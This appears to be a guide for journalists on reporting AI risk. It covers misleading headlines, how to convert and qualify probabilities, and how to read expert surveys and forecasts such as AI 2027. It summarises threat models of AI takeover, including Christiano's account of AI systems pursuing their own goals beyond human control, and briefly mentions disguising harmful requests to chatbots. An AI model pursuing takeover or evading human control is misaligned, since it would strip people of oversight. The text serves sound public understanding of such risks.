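**A question can imply yes.** A question can't be false, but parents who read only the headline "Is your child's AI tutor passing secrets to advertisers?" may assume that the newspaper had a reason to ask, even though the researchers checked nine tutoring apps and found none that did this. In an experiment with 2,057 American adults, the Engaging News Project found that question headlines drew slightly more negative reactions than traditional ones. But in *Combatting rumors around the French election*, 217 people remembered fact-checking articles equally well whether the headline asked about a rumour or denied it.

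Readers who see "could" without a probability learn only that the event is possible. One headline read "AI could black out the whole country this winter", but the power company that had listed this among 40 emergencies to plan for rated it one of the least likely. Changing "could" to "may" wouldn't help, since Fradera (2017) describes research in which readers treated "may", "might" and "could" in headlines as interchangeable. "Could" can also understate a risk. "AI could make mistakes in benefit claims" is too weak if auditors have already found 4,000 wrong decisions.

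**A quotation can replace the finding.** A headline might read "'We have lost control of these machines,' says robotics professor" when the professor's study found that warehouse staff took an average of nine seconds to stop a faulty robot. The professor did say the words, but readers will probably take them for the study's result. The Science Media Centre's *Guidelines for Science & Health Reporting* warn newsrooms not to use quotation marks to "dress up overstatement".

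The headline "Chatbot refuses all 300 requests for help with poisons" leaves out that every request in the test was blunt. Nobody tried to disguise one as a chemistry lesson or a scene from a novel. The headline suggests that the chatbot would also stop a determined poisoner, which the test didn't cover.

The headline "Chatbots miss half of heart attacks" gives no date. The researchers tested models from early 2024, but the present tense suggests that today's models miss as many. The problem grows as the link gets older, because people may come across it long after publication. Bailey and colleagues found that links fact-checkers had rated false got nearly as many views after their first month as during it.

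### What clickbait training achieved

Teaching readers to spot such headlines has had little success so far. Wasike asked 858 American social media users to pick out the clickbait from ten headlines. Half the participants then read a short tutorial on four clickbait techniques, such as withholding a name or using emotional words. The other half read one on how news stories begin. Everyone then judged ten new headlines.

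| Measure | With clickbait training | With the other tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines judged correctly, out of 10 | 5.64 to 5.90 | 5.68 to 5.84 |
| Clickbait headlines judged correctly | 3.10 to 3.36 | 3.22 to 3.30 |
| Willingness to click, read and share (1 to 5) | 2.99 to 2.85 | 2.83 to 2.79 |

Someone who guessed every time would get about 5 out of 10, so people were only slightly better than chance both before and after the training. The difference between the groups in overall accuracy could be due to chance. Trained participants improved more at recognising clickbait, but by less than a fifth of a headline.

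The trained participants also became slightly less willing to engage with headlines, mainly to read or share them. They had started out more willing than the other group, so part of the drop may just be a return to normal. The questions about engagement also covered the ordinary headlines, so the training may have made them warier of news in general.

Wasike thinks several sessions would work better than one. Even after several, a reader can spot an unnamed "he" or the word "shocking" in a headline, but can't tell from the headline alone that the writer left out a test's conditions or date. For example, "Chatbot refuses all 300 requests for help with poisons" has no such wording to warn the reader.

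### Comparing what readers believe with the source

An editor, however, has the source and can check a headline before publication:

1. Show the headline to a colleague who doesn't know the story, with the picture and summary line that will appear beside it.
2. Ask the colleague to write down what happened, who was affected, how often it happened, when, and whether it was in real use or in a test.
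3. Compare each answer with the source.
4. If an answer is wrong, rewrite the headline and show it to someone else.

If nobody is free, the editor can write the answers alone, but it is hard to ignore what you already know about a story. The editor should compare the answers with the source rather than the article, because the article may contain the same mistake as the headline. Full Fact (2021), a British fact-checking organisation, uses a weaker standard when it criticises headlines that don't reflect the article beneath them.

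Suppose researchers ask a pharmacy's chatbot 500 questions about combining medicines, and pharmacists judge 15 of its answers potentially harmful. The draft headline is "Pharmacy chatbot gives dangerous drug advice".

| What the colleague writes | What the source shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It often gives dangerous advice | 15 of 500 answers, or 3% | Wrong |
| Customers have taken the wrong pills | The researchers wrote the questions, and no customers took part | Unsupported |
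| It is still happening | The test was in March; the company changed the chatbot in June, and nobody has repeated the test | Unknown |
| I don't know which medicines | Mostly blood thinners | A gap, but no false belief |

The last answer can stay, because no headline has room for everything and the colleague knows that something is missing. The other three need a new headline, such as "Pharmacy chatbot gave risky drug advice in 3% of answers in March test". A second colleague might now think that 3% of customers get risky advice, but the researchers may have chosen unusually difficult questions. The article's first paragraph should explain how they chose them.

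The same check works on a reassuring headline. "Pharmacy chatbot's answers 97% safe, study finds" uses the same result, and a colleague who reads only that headline might write that the chatbot is safe to rely on. But if the chatbot answers 100,000 such questions a week and makes mistakes at the rate the study found, 3,000 of those answers will be potentially harmful.

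## Stating a probability that cannot be measured

The 3% in the pharmacy headline came from counting answers, but nobody can work out the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting catastrophes. A 10% chance of one is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a particular person expects it to happen, given what they know.

A comparison with a lottery clarifies what someone believes when they state such a number. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should find a catastrophe as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. If the black ball seems more likely to them, 10% overstates their belief. The comparison doesn't show whether the belief is justified. Waiting may not show it either, because ten years without a catastrophe would surprise neither someone who had said 10% nor someone who had said 0.1%.

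A reporter can still check whether a source's numbers are consistent. A probability can't fall when the outcome gets broader or the deadline gets later. A researcher who gives a 10% chance of human extinction by 2036 must give at least 10% to extinction by 2050, and at least 10% to the death of a billion people or more by 2036. If the numbers are inconsistent, the researcher probably had different outcomes in mind, and the reporter can ask which.

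### What a bare percentage leaves open

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists estimates from well-known people in AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". None of these estimates has a time horizon, and Amodei's outcome could include disasters that most people survive, so readers can't tell whether he is more worried about extinction than Hinton.

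Leaving out the time horizon can greatly change what a probability means. Suppose a headline gives "a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" and no date. One reader assumes this is the risk each year, and another assumes it is the risk over an 80-year lifetime. If the risk is the same every year, the first reading implies a 65% chance of catastrophe within ten years and the second a 1.3% chance.

The outcome that a probability refers to matters just as much. If someone puts the chance of AI taking control from humans at 15%, and thinks that half of such takeovers would kill most people, then they put the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 7.5%. Reporting their view as "15% chance that AI kills most of us" would double that figure.

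Reporting a probability without saying whose estimate it is makes an opinion look like a measurement. Besides naming the person, it helps to report how firmly they hold the view. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Hinton called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", which is weaker than offering 10% as his own best guess.

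### From ten years to one

Readers often want to know the risk over a shorter period than the source gave. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years. If the yearly risk, r, is constant, the chance of getting through all ten years is (1 − r) multiplied by itself ten times, and this has to equal 90%:

(1 − r)^10 = 0.9, so r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) = 0.0105

The yearly risk is therefore about 1.05%. Dividing 10% by ten gives almost the same answer, but the shortcut becomes less accurate as the risk grows. A 50% chance over ten years is 6.7% a year, but dividing by ten gives 5%.

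The same method works for other periods. If someone in September 2026 put the risk over the next ten years at 10%, the corresponding risk for the roughly 3.3 years to the end of 2029 would be 1 − 0.9^(3.3/10), or about 3.4%.

Most people who forecast AI risk would reject the constant rate. It suits dangers such as earthquakes, where next year is much like this one, but AI systems change every few months. If this year's systems are too weak to take over, they pose almost no such risk, but their successors in 2030 might pose a large one. The yearly risk could later fall if developers learn to control these systems, or if years without a disaster show that control is easier than people feared. The table shows three forecasts that all come to 10% over ten years.

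| How the yearly risk changes | First year | First 3.3 years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1.05% | 3.4% | 10% |
| Rises steadily from zero | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Falls steadily to zero | 2.0% | 5.6% | 10% |

A reporter who knows only the ten-year figure can't tell which row applies, so asking the source is safer than converting the number.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A constant 4% a year would give only 11.5% over three years. To reach 15%, the yearly risk has to average about 5.9% in the second and third years, so Christiano expects it to rise.

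Comparisons with other dangers also depend on the period the probability covers. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that there is a one-in-10 chance the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. A passenger would probably think of the flight they are about to take. If a 10% risk over ten years were spread evenly, it would come to about 1 in 35,000 a day, which is still far higher than people accept from an airline. The comparison is also fair in another respect, because people can't leave the planet, just as passengers can't leave a plane in flight.

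### Multiplying by a condition

Many estimates apply only if something else happens first. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by 2036. If someone does, the forecaster sees a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe by then. The overall risk from superintelligence is

0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, or 10%

This leaves out catastrophes caused by weaker AI. If the forecaster also sees a 2% chance of catastrophe in a world without superintelligence, that adds 0.50 × 0.02, or one percentage point, for a total of 11%.

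A forecaster might think superintelligence has a 50% chance of being built within the forecast period and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is built, which makes the overall chance 10%. A headline that reports "a 20% chance of AI catastrophe" drops the condition and doubles the overall figure. Reporting only the overall figure can also mislead, because it hides what evidence would change the forecast. Another forecaster might be certain that superintelligence is coming and give it a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Both would say "10%", but only the first thinks there is a good chance that nobody will build superintelligence in that period.

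Suppose the first forecaster reads about a breakthrough and raises their estimate of the chance of superintelligence from 50% to 90%. Their estimate of the risk from it rises from 10% to 18%, although they consider the technology no more dangerous than before. The headline "Expert nearly doubles estimate of AI catastrophe" would be true, but readers would probably assume the expert had found a new danger.

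### "High risk" without a number

On 9 November 2026, Christiano gave the first of three public lectures in Toronto. The transcript (Christiano, 2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, opens with a warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano then defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. Christiano thinks many people could well die, but counts it as a takeover even if nobody does.

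Christiano deliberately left out the number. There is no quantitative model of a takeover and no reference class (a set of similar past events from which to work out a rate), so any number would be someone's subjective opinion.

"High" avoids false precision, but readers have to guess what it means. It can describe how a risk compares with what people will accept, as well as how probable it is. A 2% chance of dying makes an operation high-risk, but few people would take an umbrella for a 2% chance of rain. A reader who takes "high risk" to mean "more likely than not" may therefore think Christiano's estimate is higher than it is.

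Christiano's view may have changed since the 15% figure from September. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in the second lecture he put the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress at about two-thirds, up from 50% two months earlier. Writing "high risk (15%)" would therefore attach an old number to a new statement. Infobae handled this well by keeping "high risk" and "three years" in the headline, explaining in the article why there was no number, and giving the September figures separately with their date.

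Christiano also said that the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped that people wouldn't do this, and that the real chance was therefore much lower. In his introduction to the transcript, Rob Wiblin, a sympathetic host who had the full text, first puts the risk at "perhaps as high as 50%" if people don't take significant additional precautions. A few lines later, he drops the condition and writes of driving "this risk down from 50%", as if 50% were the risk today.

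The headline of Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* goes wrong in the other direction by weakening "high risk" to "could".

Christiano also told the lecture audience that an AI accident is the most likely reason most of them will die, which is easy to misread. The claim ranks causes of death over the rest of their lives. If no other single cause were above 14%, an AI accident could come first with a probability of 15%, and it would be wrong to say "most of you will probably die in an AI accident".

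### How readers turn words into numbers

The best evidence on how people understand such words comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives each of its verbal probabilities a numerical range. "Very likely", for example, means more than 90%, but "high risk" is not on the scale.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability its authors had in mind. Some participants saw only phrases such as "very likely", some could also look up the IPCC's ranges, and the others saw a range next to the phrase in every sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The table gives the median answers.

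| Phrase | Official meaning | Without numbers in the sentence | With numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence included no numbers, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Numbers helped, but even when shown that "very unlikely" meant 10% or less, half the participants put it at 17% or more.

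The wording of the sentences may be partly to blame. Three of the six sentences about unlikely events had double negatives, such as "it is very unlikely that" heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Some people probably lost track of which outcome they were judging.

The general pattern has held up, though. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar study in 24 countries and 17 languages. People's answers were again closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and numbers next to the words reduced the problem. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) also proposes changing the IPCC's official ranges to fit how people ordinarily use the words. When Budescu and others tested such ranges on British and Australian participants, about 40% of answers agreed with them, compared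 with 26% for the IPCC's ranges.

If the same is true of AI, describing probabilities in words makes small risks seem larger and large risks seem smaller. A newspaper that calls a 5% risk of catastrophe "very unlikely" may leave readers thinking the risk is much higher, and one that calls a 95% chance of more AI fraud "very likely" may leave them thinking the chance is lower. Official definitions also differ. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean 66% to 100%, while NATO uses it to mean 60% to 90%, according to a comparison in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

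Two phrases for the same probability can also suggest different things. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) compared "it is unlikely" with phrases such as "there is a small possibility" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one of them, participants took both phrases to mean a probability of around 20%. But when asked to complete the sentence with a reason, 97% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why the event might not happen, compared with 20% of those who saw "a small possibility". When a scientist said "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for the other phrase.

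Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases such as "a small probability" because climate scientists largely agree, and "unlikely" misleadingly hints that they don't. Experts on AI catastrophe do disagree, and a reporter should tell readers so directly instead of relying on the connotations of "unlikely". A numerical range of 10% to 33% worked much like "a small probability", drawing attention to the chance that the event would happen, but it did not make people more concerned than "unlikely" did.

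### When the number doesn't register

The way a numerical probability is written can affect how large it seems. In a 2011 study by Pighin and colleagues, people judged a medical risk to be greater when it was written as "1 in 200" than as the equivalent "5 in 1,000", possibly because they pictured themselves as the one. That experiment compared two kinds of ratio, so it doesn't show whether "1 in 10" sounds worse than "10%". For AI catastrophe, "1 in 10" also misleadingly suggests that someone has looked at ten cases.

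People also pay too little attention to the total a number comes from, which psychologists call denominator neglect. In a 1997 experiment, Yamagishi found that people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it kills 24.14 out of 100, even though the second death rate is almost twice as high. The pharmacy chatbot's 3,000 potentially harmful answers a week may likewise sound worse than 3 in 100. Printing the total of 100,000 answers in the same sentence can help readers see that the rate is the same.

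Fear can make people less sensitive to the size of a probability, an effect called probability neglect. In 2001 Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1%, and only $10 when it was 99%. To avoid losing $20, which is much less frightening, the typical answer was $1 at 1% and $18 at 99%.

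A threat to everyone's life is more frightening than a brief shock, so a story may cause much the same alarm whether it reports a 1% or a 10% risk of extinction. That can be reasonable, since someone who thinks no company should take even a 0.1% risk with everyone's life has good reason to object equally to both. But a reader who forgets within an hour whether the number was 1% or 10% has learned only that AI is frightening.

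Fear may also affect how people interpret words for probability. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which people understood vague terms differently depending on the severity of consequences such as infection or death. Readers might therefore assign different numbers to "a small chance" of an AI outage and "a small chance" of extinction, which is another reason to print the number.

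### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Reporters and scientists sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that people will stop believing them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in four experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

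On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the single figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people behind the number, while the sentence lowered it slightly.

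Van der Bles and colleagues then tried this on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions about it. Some had read that unemployment was 3.9%, and others that it was an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made the figure seem less certain, but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using COVID-19 hospital statistics. Giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7, and a vague sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. A second study is closer to AI forecasting because half of its 2,309 British participants read a prediction. It gave an expected 591 deaths a day for the coming week, and some participants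 also read that the number could be anywhere between 371 and 1,081. This wide range had no detectable effect on trust.

Other studies have had different results. In one cited by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than those who saw a single number. Prior beliefs may explain some of the conflict. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected people to lose trust when a source admits uncertainty about evidence that fits their beliefs. If so, a reader who is sure that AI is dangerous might trust a warning less if it comes with a range. But when van der Bles and colleagues tested an immigration figure, they found no such difference between people with positive and negative attitudes to immigration.

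The evidence on ranges is encouraging, but none of these experiments tested a probability based only on judgment. The unemployment range came from a survey with a known margin of error, and anyone could compare the COVID-19 forecast with the actual deaths a week later. A range such as "2% to 20% by 2100" has neither advantage, and it is also proportionally far wider. The results still give reporters a good reason to replace "experts are uncertain" with the actual numbers.

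Claiming too much certainty that AI is safe can also make the public less trusting. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty*, a paper on personalised nutrition, cites research in which people were more likely to mistrust claims of absolute safety than admissions of uncertainty.

### The dispute over low probabilities

In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price (2024) argues that a probability that can't be measured and might be very low still belongs in the news. Price is a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His title is a slogan for the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

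Price argues that the burden of proof falls mainly on people who want to set existential risk aside, because a false alarm wastes money and attention, while wrongly dismissing the risk could lead to eight billion deaths. Hospital emergency departments similarly treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because sending home one person who is having one would be far worse. Criminal courts lean the other way and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

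The article responded to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and called for attention to present harms. Price wants attention to both, and compares the dismissal with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers warned that seals in the rocket boosters could fail in the cold, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The engineers had no large trials to prove their estimate, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

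The critics whom Price quotes mostly object to the attention that existential risk gets. A stronger objection is to the numbers themselves. If eight billion lives could be lost, a probability of 1 in 100 gives an expected loss of 80 million lives, and 1 in a million gives 8,000. If no evidence can show which probability is closer to the truth, the expected loss looks calculated but depends entirely on a guess. Printing "10%" makes this worse, because readers are used to percentages based on records.

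The rule can also set a standard that no technology could meet. If the acceptable risk falls in proportion as the number of lives at stake rises, NASA's target of 1 in 100,000 for seven people becomes about 1 in 114 trillion for eight billion. Price suggests a less extreme limit of about one serious accident in 10 million, taken from commercial flights. But nobody could show by judgment alone that a new technology is even that safe, so anyone who raised an alarm would always win the argument.

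One version of this objection is known as Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands action by describing a vast loss with a tiny probability. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That is true of the estimates from Hinton and Christiano, but the reply relies on numbers that critics consider unfounded, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that experts can estimate such things.

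The critics' objection that there is no evidence for 10% also applies to zero, and a government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were small. Leaving out numbers doesn't remove the guesswork, because readers will put their own number on "high risk" or "remote possibility".

Price and the critics are partly arguing about different decisions. Price gives a good reason to cover a warning from serious researchers even if the danger is improbable, but this doesn't make any particular percentage reliable. The critics give a reason to tell readers what a percentage is based on, without showing that the warning is wrong. They actually disagree about whether expert judgment about something unprecedented carries any information. Forecasters' past records offer some evidence, though forecasters who are right about next year's AI models may still be wrong about extinction.

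### Ranges, evidence grades and scenarios

The simplest alternative to a single percentage such as "12%" is a range such as "between 5% and 20% by 2036", which avoids implying that the second digit means something. The reporter has to explain whether the range is one person's uncertainty or the spread between several people, because ten researchers who each give a firm but different number can produce the same range as one who can't decide. The title of a 2019 paper by Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals may be more likely*, suggests that people perceive a wider range as less certain, even though it is more likely to contain the right answer.

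With an evidence grade, a writer states separately how probable something is and how good the evidence for it is. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes an American government climate report that calls more extreme high temperatures "virtually certain" and adds "high confidence" in brackets. For AI, a reporter could write "10% by 2036, a personal judgment with no past cases to test it against". This wording answers much of the objection about false precision. It is also clearer than "10% (low confidence)", which a hurried reader could take to mean that the risk is low.

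A scenario describes how a catastrophe could happen without giving a probability. It lets readers judge each step and can show them where someone could intervene. For example, the second of Christiano's lectures covers how a takeover might unfold, and the third covers what people could do to prevent it.

A detailed story feels more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. If the chance of an AI takeover by 2036 is 10%, the chance of one that begins with a hacked power grid in 2031 must be lower. A reporter who uses such a scenario should explain that it is one of many ways a takeover could happen, and that the 10% covers all of them.

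## Reporting experts who disagree and forecasts that change

News stories often report that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction from AI. The figure comes from surveys by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the largest in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they emailed people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues, such as the NeurIPS conference, and offered nearly all of them $50 to take part. They got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%.

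Fewer than half of the 2,778 participants answered the question that produced the 5% figure. Each participant received at most one of the question's three versions, chosen at random.

| What participants gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances in AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
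| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

All three versions cover more than extinction, because disempowerment could leave people alive but with no control over their future. "A 5% chance of extinction" therefore overstates what the typical researcher reported.

The answers to the third version are also oddly high, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, so no one had to contradict themselves, but the wording is the most likely reason for the difference.

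The wording of a question can greatly change people's forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Participants asked to name the year by which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. In an earlier study they cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of improbable events.

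The mean in the first row is three times the median because some people gave very high answers. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 14% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. An editor could take any of these headlines from the survey:

| Headline | Basis | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers put extinction risk at 5% | Median, first version | Disempowerment, and how widely answers varied |
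| AI researchers put extinction risk at 16% | Mean, first version | The typical answer was far lower |
| Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI ends humanity | 51.4%, third version | The share was as low as 41.2% for another version |
| Most AI researchers expect more good than harm from superhuman AI | 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad | Nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance |
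| AI researchers grow less afraid of disaster | The share giving extremely bad outcomes at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% | The medians on extinction did not change |

A headline can show the disagreement if its numbers come from a single question. On the question about the long-run effects of superhuman AI, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and one in ten gave at least 25%. "In 2023, most AI researchers saw at least a 5% risk of disaster from superhuman AI, and one in ten saw at least 25%" is long, but readers learn that researchers disagree and that the survey is old. The article should add that respondents were asked to assume someone would build such AI.

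### Who counts as an expert

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has newer figures, but its 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is not comparable with the 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, so it would be wrong to write that experts' fears have doubled. The 10% applies only if progress is rapid, and the two figures cover different outcomes. The panel counts an event as a catastrophe only if it kills over a tenth of humanity. That excludes a takeover that kills nobody, which the survey would count, but includes an AI-designed virus that kills a billion people and leaves the rest in charge, which the survey would not count.

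The same survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, reports that experts and superforecasters think a smaller disaster is much more likely than a catastrophe. They think a major harm event driven by AI is more likely than not by 2050. A story that quotes only this result would give readers a very different impression of the experts from one that quotes only the chance of a catastrophe.

The panel's main advantage is that it repeats its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040 had risen since the panel answered the same question in summer 2025. The panel's working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Interviewing more experts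 shows only how much they disagree, so a reporter should also ask each one for a range.

Reporters should read the exact questions even when a respected institute has summarised them. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected that post and its report after readers found that they misdescribed a question. The mistake involved a metaprediction, in which people forecast what others will judge to be true, not what they believe themselves. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that another of the institute's summaries lost the full report's nuance. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter, because its business depends on human forecasters and the summary was about AI overtaking them.

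People with different kinds of expertise give different answers, and no kind is obviously the right one to rely on. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups' forecasts, concludes that there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses".

| Group | What its members know about | How selection could affect their answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | How current systems work | Those with strong views may be more likely to answer a survey |
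| AI safety researchers | How systems might fail or resist control | People who already worry are more likely to enter the field |
| AI company staff | Unreleased models and internal results | The most worried may refuse to join, and those who stay may own shares |
| Superforecasters | How to make and revise forecasts | They earned the title on questions with much earlier answers |

Estimates of AI risk can differ by a factor of more than 100 depending on which group is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants. The concerned participants, all specialists in relevant subjects, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The organisers picked people because they disagreed about the danger, so the project can't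 show how common either view is.

Past accuracy doesn't settle which group to believe either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their answers to 38 questions with what had happened by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate.

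### Why they disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level about the beliefs behind their views on AI risk. The answers formed two clusters. Some people see AI as a controllable tool, and others see future AI as an agent with drives of its own. The table gives average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

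| Statement | Share of all who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

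The two clusters are less separate than they sound. Since 43% and 77% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of participants must have agreed both that people overstate catastrophic risks and that researchers should be concerned about them. A story that divides experts into "doomers" and "sceptics" leaves these people out.

Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Among participants familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the cause could run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Participants also read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or other technology, and it barely changed their views. One passage is a weak test, but the result doesn't support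 the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew more.

The sample is another reason for caution. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied. Only about ten people in the sample (9.3%) were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme where Field did the study.

The paper's abstract also contains a mistake that a reporter could easily copy. It says 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. In the results, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. It would therefore be false to report that four in five AI experts have never heard of a key safety idea.

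### "AI 2027" and the delayed apocalypse

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called "AI 2027". As *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, AI starts to speed up AI research in 2027, passes human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. In one of the scenario's endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

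The year in the title *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely. His median, the date by which he thought there was a 50% chance, was 2028, and the other authors' medians were later. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027*, the forecasting company, which co-wrote the project's timeline forecast, put less probability on "soon" than the main team did.

An invented forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI) shows how the mode and median can differ. The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" to mean AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

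| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 25% | 35% |
| 2028 | 18% | 53% |
| 2029 | 12% | 65% |
| 2030–2034 | 20% | 85% |
| 2035 or later, or never | 15% | |

The mode is 2027, but this forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that AGI will not arrive that year. The median is 2028, because the cumulative probability passes 50% during that year. A range, such as a 75% chance of arrival between 2027 and 2034, is more informative than either. The headline "Expert predicts AGI in 2027" reports the mode as if it were the whole forecast.

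In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the forecast had moved later. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors in such stories. Reporters compared the old mode with a newer figure based on medians. They also attributed the default forecast on the project's website to Kokotajlo, when it used the settings of his colleague Eli Lifland. The project accepts some responsibility because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

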